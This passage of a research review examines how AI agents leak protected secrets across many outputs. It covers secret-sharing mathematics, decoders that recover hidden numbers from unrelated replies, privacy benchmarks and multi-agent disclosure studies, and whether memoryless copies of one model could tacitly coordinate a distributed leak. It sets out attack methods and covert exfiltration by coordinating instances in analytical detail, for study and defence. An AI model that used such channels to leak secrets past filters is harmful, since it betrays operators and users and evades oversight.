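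This is consistent with the sum bound. An exact count among 1,000 people has 1,001 possible values, so it holds just under ten bits, and an attacker needs at least 101 such answers to learn 1,000 random secret bits. The attack works because the database releases a lot of information, spread over many answers. The support agent is safer in one respect. Customers ask it about parcels and kettles, so its replies depend on the refund code only weakly, if at all. Still, the database result is a reason not to rely on noise in single outputs when nobody limits how many an observer can collect.

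### Outputs that reveal nothing on their own

The sum bound depends on the outputs being independent given the secret. The textbook example of outputs that aren't uses the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Someone with a secret bit privately tosses a fair coin and records heads as 0 and tails as 1. One output is the coin's bit, and the other is the exclusive-or of that bit and the secret.

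| Secret bit | Hidden coin | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whatever the secret is, output A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is output B. Each output alone therefore leaks zero bits. An observer who has both can tell that the secret is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Together the outputs leak one bit, even though their separate leakages add up to zero.

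The proof of the sum bound breaks down where it adds up the uncertainties for somebody who knows the secret. Such a person would still be unsure about each output, by one bit apiece, but would be able to work out B from A. The uncertainty about the pair is therefore one bit instead of two. For any two outputs, the exact relation is

I(X;Y₁,Y₂) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂) + I(Y₁;Y₂|X) − I(Y₁;Y₂)

The term I(Y₁;Y₂|X) measures how strongly the outputs are connected by something other than the secret, and it can raise the total leakage above the sum of the separate leakages. I(Y₁;Y₂) measures how much the outputs repeat one another, and it lowers the total. In the exclusive-or example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. For two identical copies of the secret bit, the values are reversed, so the separate leakages add up to two bits while the total is only one.

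Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, extended this all-or-nothing behaviour to any number of pieces. He wanted to protect cryptographic keys, which are easy to lose if there is only one copy and easier to steal if there are several. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary locks, the cabinet would need 462 of them, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

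Shamir's threshold secret sharing splits a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it, but k − 1 or fewer leave every possible value equally likely. When k is two, the shares are points on a straight line. Whoever splits the secret sets the line's height at position 0 to the secret, chooses the slope at random and gives out the heights at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two points determine a line, so any two shares recover the secret.

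The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Take the prime 11, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3. The share at position x is 7 + 3x modulo 11:

- Position 1: 7 + 3 = 10, so the share is 10.
- Position 2: 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- Position 3: 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

Somebody with the shares 10 and 2 can find the slope by calculating 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from position 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The shares at positions 2 and 3 give the same answer. The slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from position 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

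A person with only the share 10 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, a slope of 10 would produce that share; if it were 1, a slope of 9 would. Each of the eleven possible secrets requires exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely, so the share doesn't change how likely any secret is. One share therefore leaks zero bits. Two shares reveal the whole secret, which is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, if all eleven secrets were equally likely to begin with. For larger values of k, Shamir replaced the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, a curve that takes k points to determine.

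Breaking a secret into pieces is not enough to produce this effect. If four outputs each contained a different digit of the refund code, each would leak 3.3 bits, and the total would rise by that amount with every output. The protection in Shamir's scheme comes from the random slope, which one person chooses once for all the shares. If each share came from a line with its own random slope, the shares would be independent given the secret, so the sum bound would apply and the total leak would be zero however many shares the observer collected. Memoryless sessions have no such shared value unless something outside them supplies it.

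### Two meanings of "threshold exfiltration"

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. "Threshold exfiltration" is not a settled term, and it can describe two different kinds of leak spread over many outputs. In one, the threshold is the number of shares an observer needs before any of the secret becomes visible, as in Shamir's scheme. In the other, the threshold is an alarm limit, and each release stays just below the amount that would trigger it.

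The right defence depends on the kind of leak. If the outputs are independent given the secret, a stricter alarm limit helps. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 bit per session raises the minimum number of sessions needed to leak the refund code from 133 to 1,329. A stricter limit has no effect on true shares, because each one leaks zero bits and would pass even a perfect filter. Protection then depends on how many shares the observer can collect. Stopping the release of shares before the threshold leaves the observer with no information about the secret, whereas stopping the other kind of leak halfway leaves them with part of it, because each output adds a little information.

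### Does a pipeline amplify leakage?

Agents that read one another's outputs need separate treatment. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri analyse a pipeline in which each agent has its own secret Sᵢ, works from the previous agent's output and passes on an output Oᵢ. The observer sees only the final output, Oₙ. They assume that the secrets are independent of one another and that each agent's output leaks at most εᵢ bits about that agent's own secret. Their main theorem is

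I(Oₙ;S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ Σ 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ εᵢ

An agent's allowance thus doubles for each stage that follows it. With five agents at 0.1 bit each, the allowances are 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, for a total of 3.1. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret this as an "amplification effect" and infer that early agents' leaks dominate the total.

Their own assumptions give a much smaller limit. The chain rule for mutual information splits leakage about several secrets into leakage about one secret at a time, treating some of the others as already known. Starting with the last agent and working backwards gives

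I(Oₙ;S₁,…,Sₙ) = Σ I(Oₙ;Sᵢ|Sᵢ₊₁,…,Sₙ)

Each term is the leakage about one agent's secret for somebody who knows the secrets of all later agents. The final output depends on Sᵢ only through Oᵢ, the output that agent passed on. By the data processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information about the original source, Oₙ cannot reveal more about Sᵢ than Oᵢ does. The later secrets played no part in producing Oᵢ and are independent of Sᵢ, so knowing them does not help. Each term is therefore at most I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ), and the total is at most the plain sum:

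I(Oₙ;S₁,…,Sₙ) ≤ ε₁ + … + εₙ

For the five agents, that is 0.5 bits instead of 3.1.

The doubling comes from applying the chain rule in the opposite order. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri treat the earlier secrets as known, and knowing them can make an agent's output more revealing. For example, if an agent passes on the exclusive-or of its own secret bit and the previous agent's, anyone who knows the previous agent's bit can work out this agent's bit exactly, while the output alone reveals nothing about it. To allow for this, their proof adds all the earlier leakage again at every stage. The resulting bound is correct but loose, and an upper bound of 3.1 bits doesn't show that a pipeline ever leaks that much. The argument that early agents dominate also depends on the doubling, since each agent's allowance counts equally in the plain sum.

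Both bounds require that an earlier secret reach the final output only through what the agents pass along. If a later agent also receives other information related to an earlier agent's work, it could uncover something that was unreadable in the earlier output, just as output A makes output B readable in the exclusive-or example. Neither the doubled bound nor the plain sum would then hold.

In their experiments, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri instead estimated how much each agent's output revealed about that agent's own secret, such as its private instructions or internal settings. They built pipelines of two to five language models and averaged the estimates over the agents. With LLaMA-7B models answering medical exam questions, the average rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. An adversary who tried to infer the secrets failed 42 per cent of the time with two agents, but only 21 per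 cent with five.

These results suggest that agents in longer pipelines leaked more about their own secrets, which is concerning. However, the theorem is about how much the final output reveals when each agent's leakage stays within a fixed limit, and an average of the agents' separate leakages cannot show whether the final output amplifies them. The longer pipelines also included agents with different jobs, including one that rewrote text for privacy and one that checked compliance, so the increase may not be due to length alone.

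Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained the models with a penalty on estimated leakage. This reduced the average to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, while the system's accuracy on harmless questions fell by six percentage points in both cases. In a separate test, penalising only the early agents reduced total leakage considerably but left a significant amount, and penalising every agent gave the lowest leakage. This is expected from the plain sum, since every agent can add to the total.

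## What have experiments measured when a secret is spread over many outputs?

The sum bound limits what an observer can learn from many sessions, but it only helps an operator who knows roughly how much each session leaks. Most measurements of leaks date from 2025 and 2026. Some researchers looked for traces of a secret that the model never mentions. Others counted how often models state a private fact in the wrong place, or tested whether somebody could deduce a fact from pieces spread over several agents or sessions.

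### Reading a hidden number from unrelated replies

Fairoze and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the refund-code case. They gave eight commercial models a random number one, two, four or eight digits long, told them never to reveal it, and sent them unrelated requests that the models were willing to answer. By ordinary standards the models kept the secret, since none revealed it in 160 attempts to ask for it outright.

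The researchers then trained decoders for each model. These are small language models that read replies and guess the digits. They learn from examples in which the secret is known, and the researchers could make as many examples as their budget allowed by inventing secrets. In the main test, they drew 1,000 secrets for each model and length, collected ten replies to each request, and set aside a tenth of the secrets for testing. As a check, they trained the same decoders on shuffled secrets, and these did almost no better than guessing.

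| Length of secret | Best results | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | Always correct on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole number always correct on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole number correct 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

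The first digit was the easiest to read. Even with eight-digit secrets, the best decoder for Gemini 3.1 Pro always got it right. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast both leaked something about one-digit secrets, but with four digits or more, no decoder did better than chance for either model.

The four-digit result implies a large leak per reply. By Fano's inequality, an observer who recovers a random four-digit code 82 per cent of the time must have learned at least 9.9 of its 13.3 bits. The decoder used only four replies, one for each digit, so the average reply leaked at least about 2.5 bits. This is thousands of times more than the telltale phrase leaked. An observer who can choose suitable requests may therefore need far fewer replies.

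But recovery depended heavily on the choice of request. The 82 per cent came from tailoring each request to the digits already guessed. Without tailoring, recovery on Claude Opus 4.6 was 44 per cent. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, tailoring cut recovery from 44 to 23 per cent. Requests that produced many numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing. The figures in the table are the best the researchers obtained from many combinations of requests and decoders. At two digits, every secret in the test had also appeared in training, so the decoder only had to recognise values from training. At four digits, only five of the 98 test values in the main sample had appeared in training.

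A smaller test is more relevant to ordinary conversation, where a customer is unlikely to ask the shop's support agent for a page of random numbers. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave six of the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder that compared the meaning of the replies identified the secret from the remaining text 61 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, against 10 per cent by chance. For GPT-5.4, reply length alone was enough to identify the secret 41 per cent of the time. All six models, including GPT-5.4 nano, leaked something in this way. The test was small, with 80 trials per model and a one-digit secret, but it suggests that traces of a secret can reach replies that have nothing to do with numbers.

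### How protecting a number can give it away

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to what they call suppression. A model under orders not to reveal 47 tends to avoid writing 47 anywhere, even in a list of random numbers where it would have been harmless. Other numbers take its place and become slightly more common, so the replies vary with the secret. For a secret of N digits, they measure suppression as

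S = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

P(secret) is the fraction of the N-digit numbers written by the model that match the protected number, and 10⁻ᴺ is the fraction expected if all such numbers were equally likely. A model that never writes the secret scores 1, and one that writes it at the chance rate scores 0.

If this account is right, the model should leak the number it has to protect but not other numbers in its context. The researchers tested this by adding other numbers of the same length to the context. On the leaky models, the decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but did no better than chance on the added numbers.

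The account also predicts that a sterner instruction could make the model leak more, and on some models it did. With two-digit secrets on Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5.4 per cent of digits right when a one-line instruction asked the model to keep the number private, 43.3 per cent under the standard instruction, and 64.3 per cent under a long formal policy. GPT-5.4 showed a similar rise, from 17 to 62 per cent. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the wording hardly mattered, and the decoder got between 66 and 71 per cent of digits right under each instruction.

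Length may not be the cause, because the long policy was also more forceful and more detailed. The researchers trained the decoder only on the standard wording, so some of the low scores could mean that the trace had changed rather than disappeared. Each score is also based on only ten secrets. The results don't show that an operator should drop the instruction, because a model with no reason to protect the refund code might give it to a customer who asks.

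In the tests with additional numbers, when the secret was one line in a cluttered memory file, recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38 per cent to 3 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49 per cent to about chance on GPT-5.4. Only on Gemini 3.1 Pro did it stay the same, at about 60 per cent. With four-digit secrets in the same kind of file, the decoders recovered 0.3 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.2 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is about 30 and 115 times the rate from guessing but far below 82 per cent. Even with a clearly labelled secret and few other numbers, the rates were only 1.4 and 2.3 per cent. These rates are averages over three runs, while the 82 per cent is the best of many attempts.

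Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Among the leaky models, GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less. Suppression therefore helps more to explain which models leak at all than how much they leak.

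The paper's abstract also states that more capable models leak more. Models ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to produce less varied digits, which is an indirect measure of leakage. This correlation loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out, and the researchers call it only suggestive. More direct evidence comes from comparing training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before the final stages of training to 1.37 bits after them.

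The attack mainly assumes that the observer knows how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits, and that the operator has told the model to protect a particular value. A general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. The shop's instructions to its agent name the refund code, so the shop meets both conditions if customers know that its codes have four digits. The observer must also know which model the shop uses and be able to send it many requests. The 82 per cent result on Claude Opus 4.6 took about 200,000 training replies, which cost roughly $5,000. That is a lot to spend on one refund code, but the same decoder would work against other users of the model.

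Similar methods can detect personal facts. Fairoze and colleagues used 15 facts about a fictional person from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether assistants share personal information appropriately. They put a random selection of the facts in Claude Opus 4.6's context, asked it to write everyday messages, and trained a classifier to tell from a message whether a given fact had been in the context. The classifier detected 64 per cent of the facts that were present, but also wrongly reported 32 per cent of those that were absent. A language model that looked only for stated facts detected 8 per cent and wrongly reported about 2 per cent. When the researchers adjusted the classifier to match that lower rate of false reports, it detected 14 per cent.

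The gain is modest and was measured on one fictional person. The classifier also detects only whether a particular fact influenced a message, so whoever uses it must already have that fact in mind. This is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering unknown facts about a stranger.

In a separate test, an outsider who deliberately elicited a longer number from assistant agents often succeeded on both models tested.

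### Facts that models state outright

In *CIMemories* itself, Mireshghallah and colleagues studied a more visible kind of leak. They created ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and asked models to write messages for these people to recipients such as a doctor, an employer or a landlord. Each message needs to include some facts, while others would be inappropriate to share. For example, a person's blood pressure belongs in a message to the doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. Another language model then read the messages and recorded which facts they revealed.

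With one task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1 per cent of a person's facts where they did not belong. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6 per cent, and running every task five times raised it to 25.1 per cent. GPT-5 leaked different facts on different runs of the same task.

Under this measure the total can only rise, because a single slip counts against a fact for good. The speed of the rise is more informative. If every fact had the same 9.6 per cent chance of escaping in one round of tasks, and the rounds were independent, five rounds would expose

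1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ ≈ 40 per cent

of them. The measured figure is much lower, so some facts probably escape again and again while others are rarely at risk.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often an agent that had to guard restricted items released the same item at least once in ten requests, each made in a fresh session. Extrapolation could be misleading here too. For one small model, calculating this risk from the single-request rate would have overstated it considerably, so an operator may have to run many sessions to measure the risk across them.

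The eight models tested in *CIMemories* varied widely in how much they leaked. Over five runs, GPT-4o revealed 14.8 per cent of facts inappropriately and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1 per cent. But GPT-4o's messages included only 44 per cent of the facts that the tasks needed, the lowest share of any model. Asking models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

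These leaks accumulate, but each one is a complete disclosure in plain language, so a filter configured with the facts appropriate for each recipient could in principle catch them all. Such a filter would not catch the traces that Fairoze and colleagues found, because no sentence in them states the secret.

### Facts that no single answer contains

Patil and colleagues measured how often an attacker can deduce a sensitive fact from individually harmless answers. For example, a man's purchases may together suggest that he is monitoring his heart. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold part of the information. In some, the pieces lead to a sensitive conclusion, and in others to a harmless one that a user might legitimately want. The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-32B, as the attacker and gave it a correct plan of what to ask. Because the attacker didn't have to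 work out the plan itself, the results approximate the worst case.

When the defending agents only reasoned step by step about each question, they stopped the attacker in 31 per cent of sensitive cases with Qwen3-32B and 34 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Telling those agents which combinations were sensitive, and showing them earlier questions, raised the best figure only to 39 per cent. GPT-5 stopped the attacker in 71 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning alone.

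The lower figures may overstate how much protection the agents gave. With Qwen3-32B defending, the attacker reached the sensitive conclusion 69 per cent of the time, and legitimate users reached the harmless one equally often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rates were 66 per cent. On average, attacks failed no more often than harmless requests, so many of the "blocked" attacks probably failed for the same ordinary reasons.

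Patil and colleagues proposed two defences. In the first, theory of mind, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and wants, and refuses if its answer would complete a sensitive inference. In the second, collaborative consensus, the agents pool their records of past questions and answers, then vote, and refuse if any agent votes against answering. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share of attacks that failed and the second is the share of legitimate requests that succeeded.

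| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Theory of mind | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Collaborative consensus | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

Theory of mind stopped more attacks but also turned away more legitimate users, especially with the two weaker models. Consensus did not turn away more legitimate users in these scenarios. It is less clear that collaboration caused the improvement. With Qwen3-32B, a single agent that voted several times with itself stopped 97 per cent of attacks, although it served fewer legitimate requests (57 per cent). With GPT-5, agents that were each given the list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions stopped 92 per cent of attacks and still served 64 per cent of legitimate requests, without any voting.

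All these stronger methods need a list of sensitive combinations made in advance and a record of earlier questions, and the support agent has neither.

An agent with memory can also combine the pieces itself, without an attacker. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. No single session reveals that the user is attending counselling there on that date. But if the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment, the agent may put the pieces together and mention the counselling.

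The experiment used 288 constructed cases of this kind, with three answers collected for each. A case counted as disclosed if at least two answers stated the full connection although the task did not require it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, disclosed 22.9 per cent of cases when it had the complete history in its context. Across six memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the history, the rate ranged from 5.9 to 13.9 per cent. Without any history, the rate was zero because the agent had nothing to combine.

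The links between records mattered as much to disclosure as the sensitive details did. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that tied records to the same person, but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure from the complete history fell from 25.6 to 8.7 per cent. Telling the model to respect privacy was less reliable, roughly halving disclosure with one memory system and having no clear effect with another. Masking the personal details stopped the disclosures, but with the second system the agent then completed 5 per cent of tasks, down from 20 per cent.

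### Does a longer run leak more?

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, found much less accumulation. They studied teams of cooperating agents in 485 business, financial, medical and legal scenarios. Each scenario contained a protected value that only some agents were allowed to see. The researchers followed this value for up to 20 turns and checked seven places where it might appear, including messages between agents, tool requests, shared memory, logs and the final answer.

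About 60 per cent of first disclosures came between the first turn and the third. In 970 runs, the agents' messages, logs and other written output contained 311 first disclosures:

| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that there was no sustained accumulation, although more than a fifth of the disclosures still came in the last ten turns. The timing of disclosures may partly reflect when requests for an agent to confirm a detail appeared in the script. Turns with these requests led to a disclosure 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for every other kind of turn.

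The researchers also tested whether anyone could reconstruct the protected value from material that did not state it. They ran 179,098 checks on single outputs, pairs of outputs in different places, and the combined views of two agents. An automated judge reported 550 apparent successes, but the researchers examined and rejected every one. In most cases nothing pointed to the true value, and in 60 cases one agent already had the value word for word, so nobody had reconstructed it.

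This is compatible with the findings of Patil and colleagues, who designed their scenarios so that the pieces would add up to a sensitive fact. Ogundoyin and Ikram took scenarios from an existing test that wasn't designed that way. Their result suggests that reconstruction is rare when agents do ordinary work and nobody has divided up the secret. They also looked at two outputs or agents at most at a time and excluded comparisons across sessions from their main threat model, so they did not test what an observer could learn from thousands of separate replies.

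#### More agents, more recipients

In Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios, the main danger was that an agent would state the value and others would pass it on. The study compared topologies, meaning patterns of who can send messages to whom. The share of scenarios in which the value reached an agent added by the topology ranged from 0 per cent with two agents to 52.2 per cent with seven agents in a hierarchy. The two-agent rate is zero by definition because that version has no added agents, so it is fairer to compare arrangements of seven agents. Among these, the rate was about 34 to 39 per cent when one coordinator directed six workers, and 50 to 52 per cent in the hierarchy.

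The overall chance of an unauthorised disclosure was 61 to 63 per cent in every topology. Adding agents mostly increased the number of places where the value could appear. The software framework connecting the agents made a much larger difference. With the same model and scenarios, the share of outputs that leaked ranged from 0.3 per cent with one framework to 43.4 per cent with another.

The proposed remedy, a filter called RECONS, looks for protected values in each message and checks whether the recipient may see them. If not, it encrypts, replaces, rewrites or deletes the value. Without a filter, 96.7 per cent of the values that needed protection remained readable to somebody who should not have them. RECONS reduced this to 29.25 per cent. Deleting every value that the detector found reduced it to 28.3 per cent, but preserved only 20.5 per cent of permitted disclosures, compared with 94.1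 per cent for RECONS.

The evidence for the second advantage is limited, because only ten of the 405 test scenarios contained anything the agents were permitted to disclose. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5 per cent were values the detector had missed. The filter was weakest on information without a recognisable format, such as a medical complaint or an internal assessment, and let through more than half of those protected values.

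### Eighty sessions with and without memory

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied what users reveal over a much longer series of sessions. The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US Census records, such as age, income and occupation. Each user had 80 sessions with a support agent. In one version the agent could consult summaries of earlier sessions, and in the other it started afresh each time. The researchers kept summaries in both versions, then had a language model infer the users' attributes from all of them.

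After 80 sessions, the model correctly inferred 56 to 65 per cent of attributes when the agent had used memory, depending on which of four models ran it. Without memory, the figure was 50 to 57 per cent. These averages give less weight to closely related attributes, such as personal and household income.

The difference arose because an agent with memory would mention or assume something from an earlier session, and the user would confirm it or let it pass. The summary of that session then recorded it more firmly, which made the agent more likely to bring it up again. When the researchers removed the agent's mentions of an attribute for ten sessions, later disclosures fell about twice as much as each mention's effect on the user's next message would predict.

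Users could not easily avoid giving the model more information. Correcting a mistake revealed the true value. Declining to discuss a subject also changed what the model inferred, because the simulated users refused more often when the answer was sensitive. For example, users without health insurance were more likely to refuse to discuss it, and after a refusal the model was more likely to infer that a user had none.

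When Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them, leakage fell to about the level without memory, and most of the improvement in answer quality remained. A pilot with eight human participants was consistent with the simulations. For every participant, the model inferred more attributes for the first time in sessions with memory than in sessions without it.

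The comparison suggests that making an agent stateless gives limited protection. Removing memory lowered leakage by only five to eight percentage points, and someone who kept a record of the sessions could still infer at least half the attributes. That share overstates how much they would learn, because six of the 24 attributes have only two possible values, so a guess would often be right. The summaries also reflect what users said, which an observer limited to the agent's public outputs would not see.

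### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they looked for different things in different kinds of output.

| Study | What leaks | How the outputs are related | How the researchers detect a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues | Traces of a number that the model does not state | Separate replies with the same secret in context | Decoders trained on each model |
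| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Stated personal facts | Separate messages about the same person | A language model that reads the text |
| Patil and colleagues | A conclusion from several answers | Answers from several agents to one questioner | An attacker with a correct plan |
| Yang and colleagues | A connection between facts from several sessions | One answer that draws on memory | Three language models that read the text |
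| Ogundoyin and Ikram | A stated value that agents pass on | Up to 20 turns of one run | Text matching and a language model |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Users' personal attributes | 80 sessions with the same user | A language model that reads the full record |

The detection method limits which leaks researchers can find. A language model that looks for stated facts misses statistical traces. Zero detections in 179,098 checks is therefore good evidence against reconstruction from the meaning of the text, but little evidence about whether such traces exist.

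Ogundoyin and Ikram did look for such traces in a separate test. They compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the protected value, and used a classifier to try to tell them apart by 33 features of the agents' behaviour. It was right 56.6 per cent of the time after five turns and 50 per cent, the same as chance, after twenty. They attributed the small early effect to how they had built the pairs, since one member of each pair always ran first. Their classifier had to find a pattern that held across many different scenarios and kinds of secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave each decoder thousands of replies from one model about one kind of secret. That task is much easier and closer to what a determined observer would do, so a decoder trained for it may find a trace that a general test misses.

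How the outputs relate to one another matters just as much. A model can disclose a protected value for the first time only once in a conversation, so a count of first disclosures must level off. Later turns also build on earlier ones and tend to repeat them. Separate sessions can each provide new evidence, as long as the model's replies vary. Fairoze and colleagues used a setting that makes replies vary. Ogundoyin and Ikram turned random variation off in their main experiments, so running the same scenario again would mostly have produced the same text.

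Early disclosure within a run is little reassurance to an operator with thousands of short sessions. If the first three turns carry most of the risk, an observer sees 300 risky turns in a hundred three-turn sessions but only 45 in fifteen twenty-turn sessions, although both add up to 300 turns. How much more the observer learns from the short sessions depends on whether they keep leaking the same facts. In *CIMemories*, GPT-5 leaked different facts when it received the same request again.

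## Can model instances that share no memory coordinate what they say?

Several sessions of the shop's support agent would have to coordinate without communicating to leak the refund code together. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people sometimes do this by choosing focal points, the options that stand out to everyone.

Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a fixed prize only if they name the same one. If both chose at random, they would match one time in a hundred. But people often name 1, 50 or 100, so they match far more often. These numbers help players match because each player notices them and expects the other to notice them too.

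Copies of one model seem well suited to finding focal points. They have the same weights, so the same things should stand out to them, and at the shop they also start from the same instructions. A copy could also work out what it would do and assume that its counterpart will do the same, which is called superrationality.

But being alike doesn't help with everything, and it is easy to confuse three abilities:

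- Copies may give similar answers. If a hundred sessions each mentioned the first digit of the refund code, together they would leak 3.3 bits, no more than one session would.
- A copy may understand another copy's message, although the two never agreed on what it would mean.
- Copies may divide up a task without anyone assigning the parts. At the shop, four sessions would each reveal a different digit.

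### Giving similar answers

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that other researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options, such as Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In the "pick" version, the player chooses an option. In the "guess" version, the player tries to name a partner's choice, and in the "coordinate" version, both players score only if they choose the same option. The researchers asked each model each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

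They measured agreement with a normalised coordination index:

NCI = m × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here m is the number of options, n is the number of choices collected, and nⱼ is how many of those choices were option j. The sum is the probability that two choices drawn at random are the same. Multiplying by m puts questions with different numbers of options on one scale, where random choice gives about 1 and complete agreement gives m. The table gives averages for two pooled groups, three large Llama models and two large Qwen models.

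| City and version | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

On a question with five options, an index of 2.24 would mean that two choices match 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

People's answers matched barely more often than chance when they were just picking, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models agreed almost as often without trying to coordinate as when they tried. Most of their agreement seems to come from shared habits, and thinking about a partner seems to add little. On one Nottingham question, about which prize to win, the models matched slightly less often when told to coordinate.

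Mixing model families weakened the effect. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models in Nottingham, where the best answer often depended on local culture. Longer reasoning didn't help either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Choosing the first option doesn't produce matching answers when the order changes, but the shop's instructions are in the same order in every session, so this test may understate how alike the shop's sessions would be.

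The study also included a bargaining game, in which two players separately assign disks on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, the chosen player gains the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. When paired with the recorded choices of human players, gpt-oss-120B reached a combined score of about 61, compared with 51 for two people. The players do have to divide the disks between them, but the board shows where each player sits, which suggests who should get what.

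In a third task, models guessed where rescuers had found 65 missing hikers. Prompts about landmarks and human movement brought the guesses only 11 metres closer on average, but 170 metres closer in the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature. This task tested how well models predict people, so it is weak evidence about how well copies of a model predict each other.

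### Understanding another copy's message

The sender and reader of a message must give it the same meaning, which takes more than a matching habit. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small game. One player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp for a second player, who cannot see the animal. The pair gains 10 points if the second player guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if the guess is wrong. The players have no agreed meaning for the lamp, so the sensible course is for the first player to give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. The second player can then see the animal, which guarantees a net score of 5.

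Gemini 3 Pro always used the lamp the same way, so it could play successfully with a copy of itself. It failed with GPT-5.2, which interpreted the lamp the opposite way. Each model treated its own interpretation as the natural one, although Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no real basis for choosing.

The researchers then told models that their partner was an identical copy. This made results worse, though it should have helped if a model had a stable idea of what the lamp naturally means. As the first player, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. Now it did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing. Two smaller models that had played almost perfectly also became less reliable. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they shared a convention with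 their copies when usually they don't.

They found a similar problem when models wrote programs to play a range of such games. A program did well when it played both roles, but two programs that the same model had written separately often used incompatible conventions. Two runs with the same weights therefore may not settle on the same meaning, at least when several meanings are equally reasonable.

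#### For Your Eyes Only

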